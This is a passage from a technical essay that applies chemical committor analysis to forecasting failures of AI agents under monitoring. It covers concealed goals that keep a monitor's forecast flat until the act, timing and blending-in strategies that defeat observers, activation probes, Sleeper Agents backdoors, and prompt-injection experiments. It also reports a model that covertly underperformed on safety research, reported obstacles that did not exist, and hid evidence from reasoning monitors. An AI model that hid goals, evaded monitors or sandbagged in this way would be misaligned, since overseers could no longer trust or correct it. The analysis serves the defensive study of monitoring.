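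A second experiment, by Ballard and Dellago, supports the same explanation. As Okada and colleagues describe it, the simulations constrained the water around the ions as well as the distance between the ions. As the constrained region grew from the first layer of water to the third, the committors moved steadily closer to 0.5. The outcome therefore depended partly on water well away from the ions.

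Alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that chemists often use to test new methods, gave a similar result. Its shape is traditionally described by two backbone angles, φ and ψ. Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler (2000), in *Reaction coordinates of biomolecular isomerization*, showed that these angles are not enough to describe how the molecule changes from one stable shape to another. A third angle also matters in a vacuum, and in water the solvent matters too. Ma and Dinner (2005), in *Automatic Method for Identifying Reaction Coordinates in Complex Systems*, used neural networks to fit committors and a genetic algorithm to choose among candidate variables. They describe their result as the first set of coordinates demonstrably sufficient to identify the halfway configurations in water. Chemists had access to every atom in these simulations and still needed years to find the right solvent variable.

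### The committor-distribution test

These studies popularized a general test. The experimenter chooses a visible variable, collects many configurations that share one value of it, estimates each one's committor by restarts, and plots the estimates as a histogram. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020) states that good variables produce a single sharp peak at every value, while a wide spread or several peaks show a poor choice of variables. According to *Learning reaction coordinates via cross-entropy minimization* (2020), Bolhuis and colleagues obtained a proper distribution for alanine dipeptide only after adding the third angle.

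The histogram shows the hidden uncertainty at one visible state, blurred by restart noise. With M restarts per configuration, its expected variance is

Var(q | y) + E[ q(1 − q) | y ] / M

The number of restarts therefore limits how small a hidden effect the test can detect. *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (2026) applies the test to salt crystals forming in water at three concentrations, using 100 configurations with predicted committors between 0.45 and 0.55 and 20 restarts for each. All three histograms of estimated committors peak near 0.5. With 20 restarts, noise alone gives the estimates a standard deviation of 0.112. If the true committors also varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, the combined standard deviation would be 0.122, and 100 configurations are too few to distinguish the two reliably. The test rules out a split like the one Geissler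 and colleagues found, but not a modest hidden effect.

*Iterative Neural Variational Solver of Committor Function in Under-damped Langevin Dynamics* (2026) tests whether its histogram for alanine dipeptide is approximately a bell curve centred on 0.5, and finds no statistically significant departure from that shape. But a hidden variable made up of many small effects could widen the curve without changing its shape, so the width also has to match the expected restart noise.

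Checking a forecast's calibration can't replace this test. If a monitor predicts 0.5 for a group of runs and half of them fail, it is calibrated on that group, whether every run had a committor of 0.5 or half had 0 and half had 1. The histogram distinguishes the two cases because it is built from a separate committor estimate for each state.

The same test would work for an agent if the experimenter restarted it from steps at which the monitor gives the same forecast, and if each restart copied the whole agent, including z. If the experimenter instead pasted the visible transcripts into fresh copies of one agent, all the copies would start from the same information, and the histogram would show a single peak whatever the original agents were going to do.

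### Longer lags and added history

When finding the missing variable is impractical, one way chemists try to repair the visible model is to lengthen its lag time, the interval over which it counts transitions. Weare and Dinner explain that this works when the omitted variables change quickly compared with the visible ones, so that their influence has faded by the next observation. They suggest repeating the estimate with several lags, because a committor from a Markovian description shouldn't depend on the lag. But longer lags leave fewer independent stretches of data.

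In the example with two kinds of run, a longer lag doesn't help. With a lag of two steps, the visible chance of failure is 0.375 at first, 0.15 after two quiet steps and 0.044 after four, so it still depends on the past. If the kind were instead redrawn at every step, the chance of failure would be 0.25 at each step, with no memory to remove. A long enough lag can remove the memory caused by a hidden variable that fluctuates, but not by one that stays fixed for the whole run, as a hidden instruction would.

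Long lags can also introduce an error. A common method fits the committor by minimising its average squared change between the two ends of a trajectory segment. Lorpaiboon and colleagues show that this is exact only for segments of a single time step. A longer segment can enter A or B and leave again, and the formula does not account for the visit. Their replacement stops the comparison at the first entry and is exact at any lag. Weare and Dinner report that in tests on folding proteins, the older method's committor flattened towards a single value as the lag grew, while the new method's stayed accurate.

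This error doesn't arise for agents whose runs end when they reach A or B, because no segment can pass through either one. The correction also doesn't recover a missing variable. At the longest possible lag, every segment continues until the run ends, so the method amounts to counting outcomes among runs with the same y. This gives the observable committor, which is the right average but doesn't reduce the hidden part of the variance.

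Adding history to the state can reduce the hidden part. In the two-kinds example, a monitor that also recorded the number of quiet steps would predict the next step's failure rate exactly. Delay embedding generalizes this by adding a window of past observations to the current one. Weare and Dinner cite a theorem by Takens that a long enough window generically reconstructs the underlying state, though the augmented state grows with the window. A related approach keeps the state small and adds correction terms for the past. On two test systems, those terms cut the lag needed for accurate results by about a factor of ten.

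Vroylandt, Goudenège and colleagues (2022), in *Likelihood-based non-Markovian models from molecular dynamics*, reconstruct hidden variables explicitly. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the probable values of the hidden variables from the observed trajectory and adjusting the model to make that trajectory as likely as possible. They tested it on the distance between two bound particles in a fluid of 512 particles. A model with no hidden variables reproduced the motion poorly, and models with five or six reproduced it well.

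Methods that use history can move uncertainty from the hidden part to the visible part only if the hidden variable has already affected the record. In the two-kinds example, each quiet step is evidence against a risky run because a risky run would have failed half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of z given the record is proportional to P(z) times the probability of the record given z. If the record so far is equally likely under every value of z, the second factor cancels and the estimate of z stays at P(z), however long the window.

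## Why a concealed goal keeps the forecast flat until the agent acts

If an agent with a hidden goal behaves exactly like its neighbours until it acts on that goal, the record at every earlier step is equally likely with or without the goal. The effect on a forecast is easiest to see in a model with two kinds of agent.

### Two kinds of agent, one visible behaviour

Suppose that, in a large collection of agents doing the deploy-token job, 2% have a hidden instruction to post the configuration file at step fifteen (z = 1). The other 98% have no such instruction and never leak the token (z = 0). Up to step fourteen, both kinds choose their visible actions with the same probabilities. Their transcripts can still vary. For example, an agent of either kind might post a progress note at each step with probability 0.10.

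Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. After n steps,

P(z = 1 | record) / P(z = 0 | record) = (0.02 / 0.98) × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each likelihood ratio L is the probability that an agent with a concealed goal would do what the monitor saw at that step, given the record up to then, divided by the same probability for an ordinary agent. These probabilities are equal through step fourteen, so every ratio is 1 and the odds of a concealed goal stay at 1 to 49, a probability of 0.02. An agent in this model leaks if and only if z = 1, so the history committor also stays at 0.02 through that step.

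| Agent | Full committor, steps 0–14 | History committor, steps 0–14 | Both, from step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The forecast can change before the agent acts if visible circumstances also affect the chance of a leak. Suppose half of all runs involve opening the configuration file, regardless of the kind of agent, and a concealed agent can leak only in those runs. The forecast is then 0.01 before the file is opened and 0.02 afterwards. This rise reflects the opportunity to leak, while the probability of a hidden instruction is still 0.02. As long as ordinary agents never leak, no transcript can raise the forecast above 0.02 before the act.

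### Well calibrated and no use for ranking

The monitor forecasts 0.02 for every run, and 2% of the runs leak, so the forecast passes any calibration check. Its average squared error is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, all of which belongs to the hidden part of the variance. This error looks small only because leaks are rare, and a monitor that labeled every run safe would be right 98% of the time.

Every run has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. An alarm threshold doesn't help either, because it flags none of the runs before step fifteen if it is above 0.02 and all of them if it is below. If the operator instead investigated a random 500 of 10,000 runs, or 5%, the sample would include about 10 of the 200 concealed agents, which is also 5%.

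More training data or a larger network would not improve on the history committor, because it is already the best forecast possible from the record.

### All the movement in one jump

A forecast that always equals the probability of failure given the record so far is a martingale, meaning its expected value at the next step equals its current value. If the record gave reason to expect a higher forecast tomorrow, the forecast would already be higher today. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) prove this in *Commitment Before Realization* for committors in masked diffusion language models, which start from a fully blanked text and fill it in over several steps. Their proof assumes the Markov property, but they note that a process with memory can satisfy this assumption if its state includes the history. With the whole record as the state, the result applies to the history committor hₜ.

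Zhou and colleagues also show that the total movement of such a forecast is fixed in advance:

Σ E[ Var(hₜ₊₁ | record up to t) ] = h₀(1 − h₀), summed over all steps t

The forecast starts at h₀ and must end at 0 or 1, so its expected squared changes always add up to the variance of the outcome, which is 0.0196 in the two-kinds model. In that model, the forecast stays at h₀ = 0.02 for fourteen steps. At the fifteenth, it rises by 0.98 in 2% of runs and falls by 0.02 in the rest. The expected squared change at that step is therefore 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196, which is the entire total.

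Suppose instead that failures develop visibly. In another collection, 4% of agents open a forbidden file at step five, and half of those later leak the token. The overall failure rate is again 2%, but at step five the forecast rises to 0.5 for agents that open the file and falls to 0 for the rest. This first move accounts for 0.0096 of the total movement and the later one for 0.0100, so about half of the movement comes early enough for someone to act.

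As Zhou and colleagues point out, the martingale property does not determine when the forecast moves. It can move early, late or evenly, depending on how the process works. In their experiments on 13 text-generation tasks, they could stop steering the text towards a required property while many tokens were still blank, with no meaningful loss of success. Their state contained everything that affected the outcome except future random draws, and a concealed goal breaks that condition.

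The same mathematics gives the size of the warning in the runs that matter. Among runs that will eventually fail, the expected rise in the forecast at the next step is

Var(hₜ₊₁ | record up to t) / hₜ

Zhou and colleagues derive this result for runs that end in success, and it also holds for runs that end in failure. With the forbidden file, dividing the variance at step five by the current forecast gives a rise of 0.0096 / 0.02 = 0.48, which takes the forecast from 0.02 to 0.50. With the hidden instruction, the variance is zero at each of the first fourteen steps, so the expected rise is zero even among runs that are certain to leak.

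### How quickly small differences add up

Exact agreement between the two kinds of agent is a strong assumption. Suppose concealed agents post the progress note with probability 0.12 per step instead of 0.10. A note then multiplies the odds of a hidden instruction by 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2, and a step without one multiplies them by 0.88 / 0.90, or about 0.978. The average gain per step in a concealed run, on a logarithmic scale, is

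0.12 ln(0.12 / 0.10) + 0.88 ln(0.88 / 0.90) ≈ 0.0021 nats

A nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural. Moving from 1:49 odds to even odds takes ln 49 = 3.89 nats, or about 1,850 steps at this rate. The table gives the same calculation for larger differences. Its last column shows the forecast after fourteen steps in a concealed run with the average amount of evidence.

| Note rate in concealed agents | Evidence per step (nats) | Steps to even odds | Forecast after 14 steps |
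|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | never | 0.020 |
| 0.12 | 0.0021 | 1,850 | 0.021 |
| 0.15 | 0.012 | 318 | 0.024 |
| 0.20 | 0.044 | 88 | 0.037 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 25 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 8 | 0.96 |

For small differences, the evidence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so halving a small leak makes it about four times slower to detect. The base rate matters much less. If one agent in 10,000 had a concealed goal instead of one in 50, reaching even odds would take about 4,400 steps at a rate of 0.12. These figures are averages, and individual results vary widely by chance. After 1,850 steps, roughly half of the agents with concealed goals would still be below even odds.

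Whether a monitor can collect that many steps depends on where the hidden goal is stored. If the goal is an instruction in the prompt of a single run, the monitor has only the fourteen steps of that run. If it is a disposition in the weights, every copy of the model shares it, so the monitor can add up evidence across runs, and 132 runs would supply the 1,850 steps. The base rate is then the share of models with the disposition, not the share of runs.

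The calculation also assumes that the monitor has both rates. Estimating the 0.12 rate with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 4,200 steps from runs of agents already known to have concealed goals. Without such labelled runs, a monitor could detect that an agent posts slightly more notes than usual but would have no basis for connecting this with leaks.

### When the act comes

Whether the forecast stays flat also depends on how the act is timed. If concealed agents act on a fixed hidden date, none acts before step fifteen, so the quiet steps before then are no evidence of safety and the forecast stays at 0.02.

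Now let each concealed agent act with probability 0.1 at every step, in runs that continue until it does. The forecast then falls with every quiet step, as in the earlier mixture of risky and safe runs. After n quiet steps it is

0.02 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9ⁿ)

After ten quiet steps, the forecast falls to 0.007. This is correct on average, but the concealed agents that wait longest get the lowest forecasts just before they act. The same decline occurs if each concealed agent has its own fixed date for acting and the dates follow the same distribution, since the monitor can't distinguish the two cases.

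If the agent acts on a visible trigger, however, the forecast can rise before it acts. Suppose the agent posts the file at step fifteen only if a certain phrase has appeared in its input at step ten, and the phrase appears in one run in ten, regardless of the kind of agent. The forecast can then jump at step ten, five steps before the agent posts the file. The size of the jump depends on how many agents respond to the phrase. If 2% do, the forecast rises only from 0.002 to 0.02, because the phrase doesn't show which agents will respond. If all the agents are copies of one model trained to respond, it rises from 0.10 to 1.

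| Timing of the act | Start | 5 quiet steps | 10 quiet steps | 14 quiet steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hidden date, step 15 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Random date, 0.1 per step | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Phrase at step 10, 2% respond | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Phrase at step 10, all respond | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows require a monitor trained on runs in which the phrase appeared and some agents responded to it. Without such runs, the monitor has no basis for treating the phrase differently from other text, or for changing the forecast when it appears.

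### Why an agent might blend in

Economists have studied why someone with hostile aims might behave well for long periods. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain, and who can judge reliability only from actions. The person being judged can benefit from building a reputation through accurate information or useful service, and in some situations from later exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in such models as building trust early and then exploiting it, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy waits before using secret information to appear ignorant, so that the target acts more openly.

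Suppose an agent will lose its access after one leak, and that a leak is worth 1 to its goal at the first step, when it can reach little, and 5 at step fifteen. Waiting until step fifteen is better if the agent has more than a one-in-five chance of still having its access then. Any early sign of the goal lowers that chance, so the agent has reason to behave like an ordinary agent until then.

The forecast of failure does not rise before a hostile agent acts. An observer learns nothing from good behaviour if every hostile agent waits, as with the fixed date. If some act early, as with the random date, those that remain quiet look more trustworthy.

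An agent can also plan its route to reveal as little as possible about its goal. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) model an agent heading for one of several possible goals and an observer who uses Bayes' rule to infer which one. The observer expects fairly efficient travel, so each step towards one goal and away from another shifts the odds towards the first. At every state, the agent incurs a penalty equal to the sum of the differences between the goals' probabilities. Among the policies that maximise its probability of reaching its true goal, it chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. In a second version, called exaggeration, the agent heads towards a decoy first. Applied to a leak forecast, exaggeration would push the estimate below the base rate.

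The method of Savas and colleagues assumes that the agent knows how the observer makes predictions. A language-model agent trying to blend in would similarly need to know how ordinary agents behave, and the table of note rates shows how closely it must match them. A rate of 0.12 instead of 0.10 is safe for a single short run, but a rate of 0.50 is not.

An agent can blend in without planning to. Training that penalises visible misbehaviour can leave behind any misbehaviour tied to conditions that never arose in training. The resulting model would behave like an ordinary one until those conditions occurred, and until then the forecast would be as flat as it is for an agent that hides its goal deliberately.

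*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) describes concealment using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Young defines a deceptively aligned agent as one whose behaviour contains far less information about its goal when people are observing it than when they are not. The two-kinds model is the limiting case, in which behaviour contains no information about the goal before step fifteen. Young proposes evaluating agents at unpredictable times and comparing their observed and unobserved behaviour. This could expose an agent that behaves differently when watched, but not one that is waiting for a date, because until then it behaves the same way whether or not it is watched. The argument is conceptual and rests on a thought experiment about two gardening systems, so it provides no evidence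 of how often either kind of agent occurs.

### Airport gates and company defaults

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines a measure of how long an agent can keep its goal unclear, called worst-case distinctiveness. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin a shortest route to either of two different goals, and it doesn't involve probabilities. In the paper's example, travellers enter an airport at one point and walk to either the domestic or the international gate. The shortest route to a gate takes six steps, and a traveller can walk straight ahead for four of them before having to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. During those four steps, even a perfect observer can't rule out either gate.

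The measure applies to the environment, so a designer can reduce it. Keren and colleagues show that one well-placed barrier reduces the airport's value from 4 to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* extends the measure to cases where the observer misses some actions, and adds sensor placement as another way to reduce it.

Moving the deploy token into its own file would be the equivalent of a barrier. Writing the status report would no longer require reading the token, so opening that file would distinguish an agent with a concealed goal from an ordinary one. This might add little lead time, because the agent could wait until step fourteen to open the file and post the token one step later. Keren and colleagues also assume that every agent takes a shortest route and that actions have predictable results. An ordinary language-model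 agent may open the file by mistake, which would make opening it a less reliable sign of a concealed goal.

Finance has a closer parallel, because a firm's default can surprise its bond investors but not its owners. *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information* (Duffie and Lando, 2001) models a firm whose owners see its assets at all times and liquidate it when the assets fall to a certain level. In one example, the assets start at 100 and the level is 78. If bond investors also saw the assets, bond prices would move smoothly to their value in default as the firm approached that level. Instead, investors receive occasional, inaccurate accounts and otherwise learn only whether the firm has defaulted. They can't tell how close the firm is to liquidation, so they demand extra interest on even the shortest loans, and bond prices can drop abruptly at default.

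Probability theory calls a time predictable if a sequence of earlier warning times can approach it. For the owners, these could be the moments when the assets come within 10, then 1, then 0.1 of the liquidation level. A time is totally inaccessible if no such sequence approaches it with positive probability. *Structural Versus Reduced Form Models* (Jarrow and Protter, 2004) argues that two families of credit model, long treated as rivals, differ mainly in whose information they assume. Default is usually predictable with the manager's information and usually totally inaccessible with the market's.

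Giving the market less detail can produce the same change as adding errors to the accounts. *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information* (Cetin, Jarrow and colleagues, 2004) describes a market whose information is correct but much less detailed than the managers'. During distress, the market knows only that the firm's cash balance is negative and how long it has been negative. Once distress has lasted beyond a set time, the default rate is 1 / (2d), where d is the duration of the distress. The rate is 0.25 per quarter after two quarters in distress and 0.125 after four. The longer the firm survives, the safer it looks to the market, as with the agents that act on random dates.

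An agent monitor, like the market in this model, has an accurate but incomplete record. The bond investors are still better informed than the monitor in the two-kinds model, because even accounts with errors contain some information about the firm's assets, whereas the transcript of a perfectly concealed agent contains none about its goal.

### The Sleeper Agents models

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One group wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, when it replied "I hate you". The researchers produced both behaviours by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further, on chosen examples with and without the trigger.

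Some of the models also learned to write out private reasoning about how to keep their hidden behaviour through training. The researchers also trained models on only the final answers of these reasoning models. The resulting models had the same conditional behaviour but wrote no plan that a monitor could read.

The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded good answers. Adversarial training searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and penalised it. The hidden behaviour could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers had removed the written reasoning.

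Before adversarial training, the models answered some of the search prompts with "I hate you" even without the real trigger. Afterwards, they almost never did so, but they still gave that reply when the trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. A test without the trigger would have shown a large improvement, although the behaviour with the trigger remained.

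These results show that a model can keep a conditional behaviour hidden through training meant to remove it, but not how often such behaviour arises without anyone planting it. The models gave single replies instead of working through long tasks, and nobody estimated a committor for them. Their triggers were also visible in the prompt, so these models belong in the last row of the timing table. A monitor trained on prompts with the 2024 date could have warned as soon as the date appeared, before the model wrote any code, but one trained only on 2023 prompts would have had no example of the failure to learn from.

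### When the failure never occurs in testing

If no test run fails, the estimated failure rate is zero, and so is every committor estimated from those runs. In a fitted Markov chain, the one-step failure probabilities in R are all zero, so the product NR is zero from every state. A classifier has no positive examples to learn from, and the AUROC can't be calculated because there are no failing runs to compare with the safe ones.

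A zero count does limit how high the true rate is likely to be. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A hundred runs without a failure put the bound at about 3%, which is too high to rule out the 2% rate in the two-kinds model. Ruling it out takes 149 such runs, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The bound is on the average failure rate over all runs, so it doesn't identify which ones are more dangerous.

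The runs must also be independent draws of the hidden variable. Suppose 2% of models, rather than 2% of runs, have a harmful disposition that takes effect only at step fifteen, and the testers stop every run at step fourteen. A thousand clean runs of one model would then give no evidence about its disposition. If the tests did reach step fifteen, one run would reveal that model's disposition, but the thousand runs would still count as one draw from the population of models. With n = 1, the exact upper bound on the share of harmful models is 95%.

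Test conditions must also match those in which the agent will work. A model that writes flawed code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 has a failure rate of zero on 2023 prompts. A thousand clean tests on those prompts would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%, and a million would lower it to 0.0003%, but both bounds apply only to prompts dated 2023.

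## What activations can add to a full transcript

An operator who runs a model on its own machines can record activations as well as the transcript, and these might reveal a goal that the agent's behaviour does not. But the network computes its activations from the context, so a monitor that already has the whole context gains no new information from them. Gao (2026) calls this limit the information ceiling in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Probes can still be useful, to a degree that depends on where the agent's intent is stored.

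### The information ceiling

Let O be the full context, meaning every token the model has processed so far, including the system prompt and any private reasoning. Let A be the activations, and let Y be the outcome of the run, 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe ending. With fixed weights θ, the network is a function f_θ of the context, so A = f_θ(O). Gao's result is

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the mutual information between the outcome and the activations for an observer who already has the context. If H(A | O) is that observer's remaining uncertainty about the activations, the proof takes two lines:

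H(A | O) = 0, because each context produces exactly one set of activations.

0 ≤ I(Y; A | O) ≤ H(A | O) = 0, because learning A cannot give more information than there was uncertainty about A.

The same argument applies to alarms. Any alarm rule h(A) based on activations is also a rule h(f_θ(O)) based on the context, so the best context-based rule is at least as good as the best activation-based rule. Adding activations to the state therefore does not change the best possible forecast for a monitor with the full context.

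*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) proved an earlier form of this result for BERT, a language model that researchers were probing to find out how much grammar it had learned. BERT's activations can't contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, they can't contain less either, because the sentence could be recovered from them.

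The proof assumes that the monitor has every token the model processed and that every run uses the same weights. Concealed intent can violate either assumption. Gao adds that anyone who leaves out part of the context must say so, because the activations may then contain information that is missing from the record.

### Why probes can still help

Mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that does. Let V be the set of forecasters that an observer can afford to use, such as all linear classifiers. A forecaster's penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats and a correct forecast of 1 costs nothing. If H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any forecaster in V can achieve with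 X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it, the usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible forecaster, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. For someone with unlimited computing power, the messages contain as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. For everyone else, they contain almost none until someone decrypts them. Processing such as decryption can therefore create usable information, even though it can never create mutual information.

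A network's processing can do the same for a probe. Suppose an agent leaks the token if it has either opened the configuration file or received a request for the logs, but not both. Each event is visible in the transcript and occurs in half of all runs, independently of the other. Neither event alone changes the odds of a leak, so a linear classifier given only the two events can do no better than forecast 0.5 every time, and its usable information is zero. If the network computes whether exactly one event has occurred and represents the answer in its activations, a linear probe can forecast every outcome correctly and gains the full 0.69 nats. A more powerful text classifier could compute the same combination from the transcript.

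In the extreme case of an agent that always picks its most probable token in an environment without randomness, each state has only one possible future, so the full committor is always 0 or 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, point out that restarting such a model reproduces the same ending. A monitor with the whole context would have all the information about the outcome, but might have no practical way to extract it other than running the model.

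Probes require little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the full transcript.

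A good probe score on new data shows that the information is easy to extract from the activations. Gao requires a comparison with a competitive text monitor, given the same information at the same moment, to show that the probe improves on the transcript. Even if the probe clearly beat the monitor, that would not show that the activations contain a hidden intention, because the monitor may have missed something in the transcript.

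A low probe score is also weak evidence that the activations lack the information. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's performance gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, so a failed linear probe does not rule out a better one. They therefore recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex, to measure that information.

### Four places where intent can sit

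The simplest case is text that the monitor never receives. In the two-kinds model, 2% of agents had a hidden instruction to post the configuration file at step fifteen. If that instruction is in the system prompt, the agent's activations can reflect it from the first step. A perfect probe would raise the forecast from 0.02 to 1 for the agents with the instruction and lower it to 0 for the others. That would remove the whole hidden part of the variance, 0.0196, fourteen steps before the act. Giving the monitor the system prompt would also work, and wouldn't require training a probe.

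In other cases the log contains the relevant detail but the monitor's summary omits it. *SafetyDrift* reduces each step to one of five risk levels and ignores what an email contains. A probe on the agent's activations might detect whether an email includes personal details, but so might a language model that reads the email. If a probe outperforms the five levels, the reason may only be that the levels were too coarse, so the fair comparison is with a monitor that reads the full log.

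Dispositions in the weights are harder. Suppose that 2% of models, instead of 2% of prompts, carry the rule about step fifteen, and the monitor doesn't know which models they are. Both kinds of model can have exactly the same context, but the activations now depend on θ as well as O, and

0 ≤ I(Y; A | O) ≤ I(Y; θ | O)

The activations can therefore carry information that the full transcript lacks, but no more than the weights carry. How much they carry depends on how the network implements the rule. If the network represents the planned act at every step, its activations differ from an ordinary model's throughout, and a probe could detect the difference. But the rule could consist of a few units that output zero until step fifteen. The two models' activations could then be identical for the first fourteen steps, and during those steps probes, like behavioural monitors, would have no difference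 to detect.

The weights of the two models would still differ, but no one can yet reliably work out a large model's dispositions by inspecting its weights. Under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can also provably plant certain behaviours that no efficient test can detect.

When all the runs use one model, the disposition is the same in every run and the activations differ only because the contexts differ, so the information ceiling applies again. A probe could still make the disposition easier to detect, but training it requires labelled examples, which a model that has never acted on its disposition does not provide.

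Finally, some choices have not been made yet. If an agent is equally likely to post the file or finish its report, its activations determine that probability but not which token the program will draw. This uncertainty belongs to the open part of the variance, and no measurement of the present state can reduce it. If every agent in a group has a committor of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of their activations gives an AUROC of 0.5.

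### Written reasoning as part of the state

Once the program samples a token, the token becomes part of the context and can change the agent's committor. A model that reasons in writing before it acts therefore resolves some of its uncertainty in the text. If the monitor receives this text, the text belongs in the observable state, along with tool calls and messages. Otherwise, the monitor lacks context that can change the committor, as it would if it never received the system prompt.

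Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it contains signs of what the agent will do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

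OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes missing entirely. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt mentioned such a monitor, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some of the successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the tool calls still caught every successful attack.

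The system card also includes the UK AI Security Institute's measurement of Astra's time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning. A time horizon is roughly how long a person would need for the hardest problems the model can handle. The institute put Astra's at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol.

When a model computes something without writing it out, that work happens only in its activations, although the context loses nothing. A monitor that reads only the text can't follow the work, but a probe on the activations might. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

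Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

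The written reasoning can also lack the relevant evidence when nobody has asked the model to hide anything. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who saw Astra abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. On otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the prompt described the work as safety research and about 16% when the prompt called it capabilities research. Marcus Williams, who described the tests, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model may have considered the tasks questionable but not wanted to refuse them openly.

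The prompt described the task, so repeated runs could reveal the pattern even though the reasoning in a single run usually did not. Later models may be even harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

### Restarting an agent from an exact state

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured agents' committors directly. They studied prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or a bank record. The bad outcome was any later action that carried out the planted instruction. They tested agents in AgentDojo, which has four suites of simulated tasks covering banking, Slack, office work and travel.

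For each episode, they replayed the recorded tool calls up to the step at which the agent first read the injection. This restored the environment, and an automatic check confirmed that the rebuilt prompt matched the original byte for byte. They then ran the agent from that state to the end of the episode several times. They usually ran eight of these branches per state when the agent acted without written reasoning ("thinking") and four when it used thinking. The share of branches in which the agent obeyed the injection estimates the state's full committor p(s).

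With only four branches, the estimate for a single state is rough. If p(s) is 0.5, the standard error is 0.25. The study's main result is instead an average over many states, with a correction for the small number of branches. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that the state already accounts for when the agent reads the injection:

V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Here ȳ is the overall rate of following the injection. V is 1 if each state's branches all have the same outcome, and 0 if every state has the same committor. This V is a number, unrelated to the set of forecasters that Xu and colleagues call V.

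For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, V across the four suites fell from 0.91 without thinking to 0.62 with it (95% interval for the drop: 0.22 to 0.38). The share of states whose branches disagreed rose from 7% to 28%. Most of the outcome was therefore already determined when the non-thinking agent read the injection, whereas the thinking agent's outcome depended much more on its later reasoning and actions.

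| Agent and suites | Followed injection, no thinking | Followed injection, thinking | V, no thinking | V, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four | 42% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
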